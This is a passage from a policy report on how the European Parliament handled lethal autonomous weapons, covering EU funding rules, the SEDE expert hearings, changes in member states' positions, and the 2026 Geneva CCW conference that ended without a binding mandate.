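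### Article 36's reading, and how the Commission applies the clause

Before the regulation was final, Minor warned that the clause could be read as covering only systems with no possibility of meaningful control, and only when they strike people. That reading would exclude weapons that target vehicles, as well as weapons that allow meaningful control but that an army might, without clear rules, use with hardly any. She asked the EU to interpret the text "boldly and progressively", closer to Parliament's 2018 definition, and to let outside experts comment on proposals for putting it into practice, but she did not ask members to reopen it.

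In practice, the Commission deals with these questions mainly through an ethics review. Companies applying for funding first assess their own projects, then the Commission and independent experts screen the proposals. Those that raise serious ethical issues get a deeper assessment, which can lead to conditions in the funding agreement. According to Article 36, applicants must state which of a weapon's functions will be automated or autonomous, and whether AI could make it indiscriminate. If the system supports human decisions, they must explain how people will keep meaningful control over the most important parts of the process.

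These are good questions, but the first answers come from the companies applying for the funding. Article 36's paper names no project that the Commission has refused under the clause. In April 2024, three years after the regulation took effect, the group was still recommending that officials come to international discussions and explain how they apply the test. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the Commission reads the clause narrowly or as Minor hoped.

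The bar has spread to other EU defence spending. Kulueva and Bidas found it in two EU defence texts from 2023, and found a 2024 Commission document that also rules out buying such weapons. The evidence for 2025 and 2026 is thinner. On 25 June 2026 SEDE, by then a full committee, and the industry committee adopted their position on AGILE, a programme to get technologies such as AI and robotics to European armed forces quickly. The main points at the top of the European Parliament's press release, *MEPs back new EU defence innovation programme* (2026), are fast innovation, simpler rules for small firms and access for Ukraine. None concerns autonomous weapons, but the bar could still be in the legal text.

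### One weapon under each definition

A loitering munition is a drone that carries a warhead and circles over an area until it finds a target. It might detect radar signals, compare them with a stored list of enemy types and dive on the first match without anyone approving the attack. This would probably kill some of the radar site's crew.

In the EPP's 2018 draft, Gahler and colleagues counted weapons as autonomous only if they were designed to depart from their original task. The munition's original task is to hunt radars, so it is not autonomous under that definition.

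Under the 2018 resolution, the answer is nearly the opposite. No person has meaningful control over which radar the munition selects or when it attacks, so it counts as a LAWS, which members wanted banned. The exemption for missile defence doesn't apply, because the munition attacks radar sites rather than incoming missiles. A government would have a stronger case under the exemption for "automated" systems, and the January 2021 resolution would make that case easier to argue. In it, members asked the Commission to define an AI system as autonomous only if it is not limited to predetermined instructions, and a munition working through a stored list is arguably limited in that way.

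Under the funding clause, whether the EU could pay for the munition depends first on whether it has a radio link. If an operator could use the link to approve or cancel an attack, there is a "possibility" of control, and the EU could fund the project even if the army planned never to use the link. Without a link, it depends on whether the attack counts as a strike against humans. A narrow reader would say it doesn't, because the munition looks for radars, and would approve the money, while a broader reader would object that the radars have crews. The manufacturer could also argue that the munition is a defensive countermeasure, because destroying radars protects friendly aircraft.

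The Red Cross's 2021 recommendations apply regardless. Under them, the munition is an autonomous weapon because no person chooses the specific target. The proposed ban on weapons that apply force against people would probably not cover it, since it aims at equipment, but states would still have to prohibit it if its users could not predict its effects. Otherwise, it would need human supervision and limits on its targets, duration and area of use. Twenty minutes over a remote military radar station might be acceptable, while six hours over a city would almost certainly not be.

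## Whom has SEDE heard, and have governments followed Parliament?

SEDE held a public hearing on AI and security in October 2018, four weeks after the full Parliament had voted for a ban on autonomous weapons. It helped run another in March 2021, six weeks after the second resolution. Both hearings came too late to shape the resolutions, but they show whom SEDE was willing to hear. Of the ten outside experts who spoke on the defence panels, one belonged to the campaign and none to the Red Cross.

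### The October 2018 hearing

The day after the first hearing, Teffer (2018) reported in the news article *AI experts tell MEPs ban on 'killer robots' is unrealistic* that experts had poured "cold water" on the ban. One was Wendy Anderson, a former Obama administration official then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. "I don't think bans work," she told members, citing the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had not stopped North Korea from building a bomb.

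SEDE itself held the hearing with the Foreign Affairs Committee, as The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch research institute, confirms in *Tim Sweijs at the European Parliament SEDE Public Hearing*. SEDE's chair, Anna Fotyga, opened and closed it. Anderson shared the first panel, on the future of defence, with HCSS's Tim Sweijs. Allan Dafoe, who ran a programme on AI governance at Oxford, and Marcel Dickow of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs spoke on the second, on regulation.

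Anderson's example shows that a treaty can fail to stop a determined government, but it doesn't show that the nuclear treaty made no difference to the many other countries that could have built a bomb and didn't. A better argument would have been that a ban on autonomous weapons could be harder to enforce than the nuclear treaty. Inspectors can look for enriched uranium, but, as the ICRC had pointed out, an autonomous weapon may differ from a remote-controlled one only in its software.

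The headline also made the experts sound more united than they were. In *AI*, an account for The Parliament Magazine, Singh (2018) quotes only Anderson as opposing a ban. Sweijs spoke mainly about heavy investment by the United States, China and Russia, which he thought would change the character of war. Dafoe argued that the EU could counterbalance the United States and China and help redirect an AI arms race. His argument is compatible with a treaty, though Singh doesn't quote him asking for one.

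Singh also says that military AI might spare civilians by targeting more precisely, but that governments might go to war more readily if they had to send fewer soldiers. Singh adds that poorly tested systems could escalate a crisis, much as automated trading can crash a market.

Geoffrey Van Orden, a British Conservative on SEDE and a former army officer, thought autonomous weapons were "already with us" and cited Israel's Iron Dome missile defence as an example of successful military AI. He saw the key issue as how much control humans keep over activating a weapon, identifying targets and deciding whether to engage them, which was nearly the same question campaigners were asking. He wanted engineers to build human control into future systems from the start, which an army could do with or without a treaty.

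### The March 2021 hearing

Campaigners did better at the second hearing, which SEDE held on 4 March 2021 with the temporary Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA). The official minutes, the European Parliament's *Audition commune sur la dimension politique extérieure de l’IA* (2021), list six experts, including Elizabeth Minor of Article 36. Fifteen members spoke in the discussion afterwards.

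In her five minutes, Minor said many of the states developing autonomous weapons had spoken against new law, perhaps because they wanted to have the weapons before discussing controls. She thought the other states should go ahead with a treaty anyway. Even without every country, it would force its members to work through the difficult questions, and its standards could influence military practice and later agreements.

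This partly answers Anderson. Minor claimed only that clear rules among willing states would be worth having, not that a treaty would stop every government. It is much less certain that such rules would restrain unwilling states. Armed forces might avoid a weapon their allies had outlawed because joint operations would become awkward, but an adversary would not have that reason.

Minor also explained why a simple ban would not be enough. Autonomy comes from how an army sets up and uses a system, so autonomous weapons are not a distinct class of object the way landmines are. The same drone could be acceptable in one configuration but not in another. She therefore wanted to prohibit systems that people cannot control and autonomous systems that target people, and to require states to keep control of all other autonomous systems.

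Two of the other experts dealt directly with human control. One was Pieter Elands of TNO, a Dutch research organisation. According to the European Parliament's *The External Policy Dimensions of AI* (2021), a working paper on the hearing, he thought engineers could keep autonomous systems within the goals and the legal and ethical constraints that people set, which he called the "orthogonality principle". TNO's framework called for detailed explanations before, during and after a mission, so that someone remained accountable.

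Elands also raised a problem for the campaign by arguing that states could not fully prohibit weapons that lack meaningful human control until they had agreed internationally on a definition of it. A treaty's final wording would need such a definition, but the lack of one is a weak reason to delay talks, since governments would presumably settle the definition by negotiating. The campaign's 2019 treaty paper had already offered them a list of possible elements.

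Anja Dahlmann of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, who headed an international panel of researchers on regulating autonomous weapons, suggested that a human operator needs, at a minimum, to understand the situation and have some way to intervene. Members' January resolution had required only a way to intervene. Dahlmann's standard would rule out an operator who can switch the weapon off but doesn't know what it is about to hit.

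She was less enthusiastic than Minor about a treaty. She proposed a "Treaty Plus" approach, with some binding law and some softer rules that states could update as the technology changed. She thought EU governments could start by agreeing on a definition and then write its main principles into national law.

The other three had different priorities. Mircea Geoană, NATO's deputy secretary general, wanted a common framework for responsible AI based on democratic values, and Gilman Louie of the US National Security Commission on AI wanted a transatlantic dialogue on new technologies. François Arbault, a defence industry official at the European Commission, told members that the EU's coming AI law would not cover military uses because its legal basis did not allow it.

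The ICRC did not speak at either hearing, though it may have spoken at one of the many others SEDE held. SEDE and the human rights subcommittee also reportedly held a workshop on human control in July 2026, where Netta Goussac of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) spoke.

### EU governments in 2018 and 2026

Parliament's resolutions were meant for governments, and in 2018 most of the larger ones were unenthusiastic. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots surveyed several EU members' positions that September. The main evidence for late 2026 is two Guardian reports summarised by Bot Mutiny, a website covering AI. Its summaries are *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which covers the weeks before the CCW review conference in Geneva, and *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which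 covers the conference itself.

| Government | September 2018 | October and November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Called for a mandate to negotiate binding law, with Brazil and Chile | One of seven states leading the push for a treaty within a year |
| Belgium | Ignored calls from its own parliamentarians, AI experts and NGOs to pursue a ban | One of the same seven |
| Ireland | Thought it "premature" to negotiate new law | One of the same seven, and leader of a 50-state call for a negotiating mandate |
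| Italy | Saw possible benefits in autonomy and thought existing rules could be enough | Joined the Irish-led call |
| France | Wanted a non-binding declaration as the end goal | Joined the Irish-led call, but reportedly resisted binding law in November |
| Germany | Wanted a non-binding declaration as a step towards law | Same as France |

Ireland's position changed the most. It disappointed campaigners in 2018, but on 22 October 2026 it led the call for a time-limited expert group that would meet for 25 days in 2027 and produce a draft protocol that year.

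The positions of France and Germany are less clear. In October they signed a call for negotiations on a protocol, which would bind the states that joined it. A month later the Guardian counted them among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, although it also described European states in general as supportive of a protocol or at least willing to consider one. The two governments may have supported talks but hoped for a non-binding result, or they may have compromised during the conference to get a deal. Their signatures in October are therefore not firm evidence that they wanted binding law.

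The Irish and Belgian changes cannot safely be credited to Parliament, even though both countries now want something close to what its members demanded in 2018. Eight years passed between the survey and the conference, and in that time the ICRC came out for binding rules, and wars in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East made the weapons a more immediate worry. Belgium's government was also under pressure at home as early as 2018. Austria was already asking for a treaty that year, so it needed no persuading.

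The other four states in the leading group, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, are outside the EU. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count, taken halfway through the conference. Since the EU has 27 members, at least 71 of the 98 were countries over which the European Parliament has no particular influence. Whatever persuaded them could have persuaded Ireland as well. The United Kingdom, which was still in the EU in 2018 and so among the governments MEPs were addressing, did not back the Irish statement.

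An Irish or Belgian minister citing the resolution as a reason for the new policy would be much better evidence, as would a change of position within months of the vote.

### The appeals before the conference

The most prominent appeals were addressed to governments rather than Parliament. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly called on governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. By August 2026 governments had not begun negotiating one. The heads of the two organisations appealed again that month, warning that the "risks have intensified", according to Euronews' *UN and Red Cross warn 'risks have intensified'* (2026).

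In October the campaigning organisation WeMove Europe started a petition to European heads of state and government. *Stop Killer Robots* (2026) asked them to begin treaty negotiations in the CCW, ban autonomous weapons that target people, ban systems whose effects nobody can reliably predict, and set rules guaranteeing meaningful human control. The ICRC had recommended the same two bans in 2021. WeMove promised to take the petition to the meeting if it reached 100,000 signatures, and argued that leaders would not act unless they felt they had public support.

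WeMove was sensible to address governments, because they would decide the matter in Geneva and Parliament had already given its support several times. Four days before the conference opened, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) also addressed states, warning that a failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

### The November 2026 conference

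The conference began on Monday 16 November with a dispute over procedure. Russia blocked the agenda, as Løvold reported, and its objections forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. A clear majority still backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states supported a one-year deadline.

By Thursday evening the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording they haven't agreed. Some delegations wanted a text that would mostly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". The majority then made one concession after another, and Løvold followed the wording through Friday and into the night:

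- On Friday afternoon the draft proposed negotiating a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain.
- After several changes, this became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
- At about 2:00 on Saturday the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It was no longer a mandate for a treaty, because it left open whether the instrument would bind anyone.
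- By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates heard that the head of its delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The final text promised neither the negotiations nor the prohibition that members of the European Parliament had asked for in 2018.

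Observers disagree about how much blame the United States deserves. Løvold blames both the United States and Russia for weakening the text, and Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules. But diplomats who spoke to the Guardian accused Russia of filibustering and said the American delegates had been looking for a compromise. These accounts are compatible, since the United States did not want a binding treaty but Russia seems to have been the one that refused the last, already diluted version.

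The conference chair, Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, says in The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) that the 128 states now have two years to draft the instrument. The rules could be legally binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Because the states must agree by consensus, Russia or the United States can still veto binding rules.

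Thöni called the deal a significant achievement. The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed it as a "significant step forward" in a statement that Ziegler reproduces. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". That assessment seems about right if the alternative was no mandate, although a weak mandate also gives reluctant governments a reason to oppose talks elsewhere for two years.

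Campaigners were harsher. Nicole van Rooijen, executive director of Stop Killer Robots, said the delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the researchers' 2015 letter, called the result an "empty agreement". Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months, and dismissed an American proposal to spend five years on a mandate.

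Some observers and former military officers want states to consider talks outside the CCW, Reuters reported, and Løvold thinks supporters of a treaty now have no other choice. Governments also negotiated the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, on which Docherty worked, outside the CCW, and the United States, Russia and Israel never joined. Minor recommended a similar treaty on autonomous weapons to SEDE in 2021. Anderson's 2018 objection would apply to it, since the countries most likely to build the weapons could stay out.
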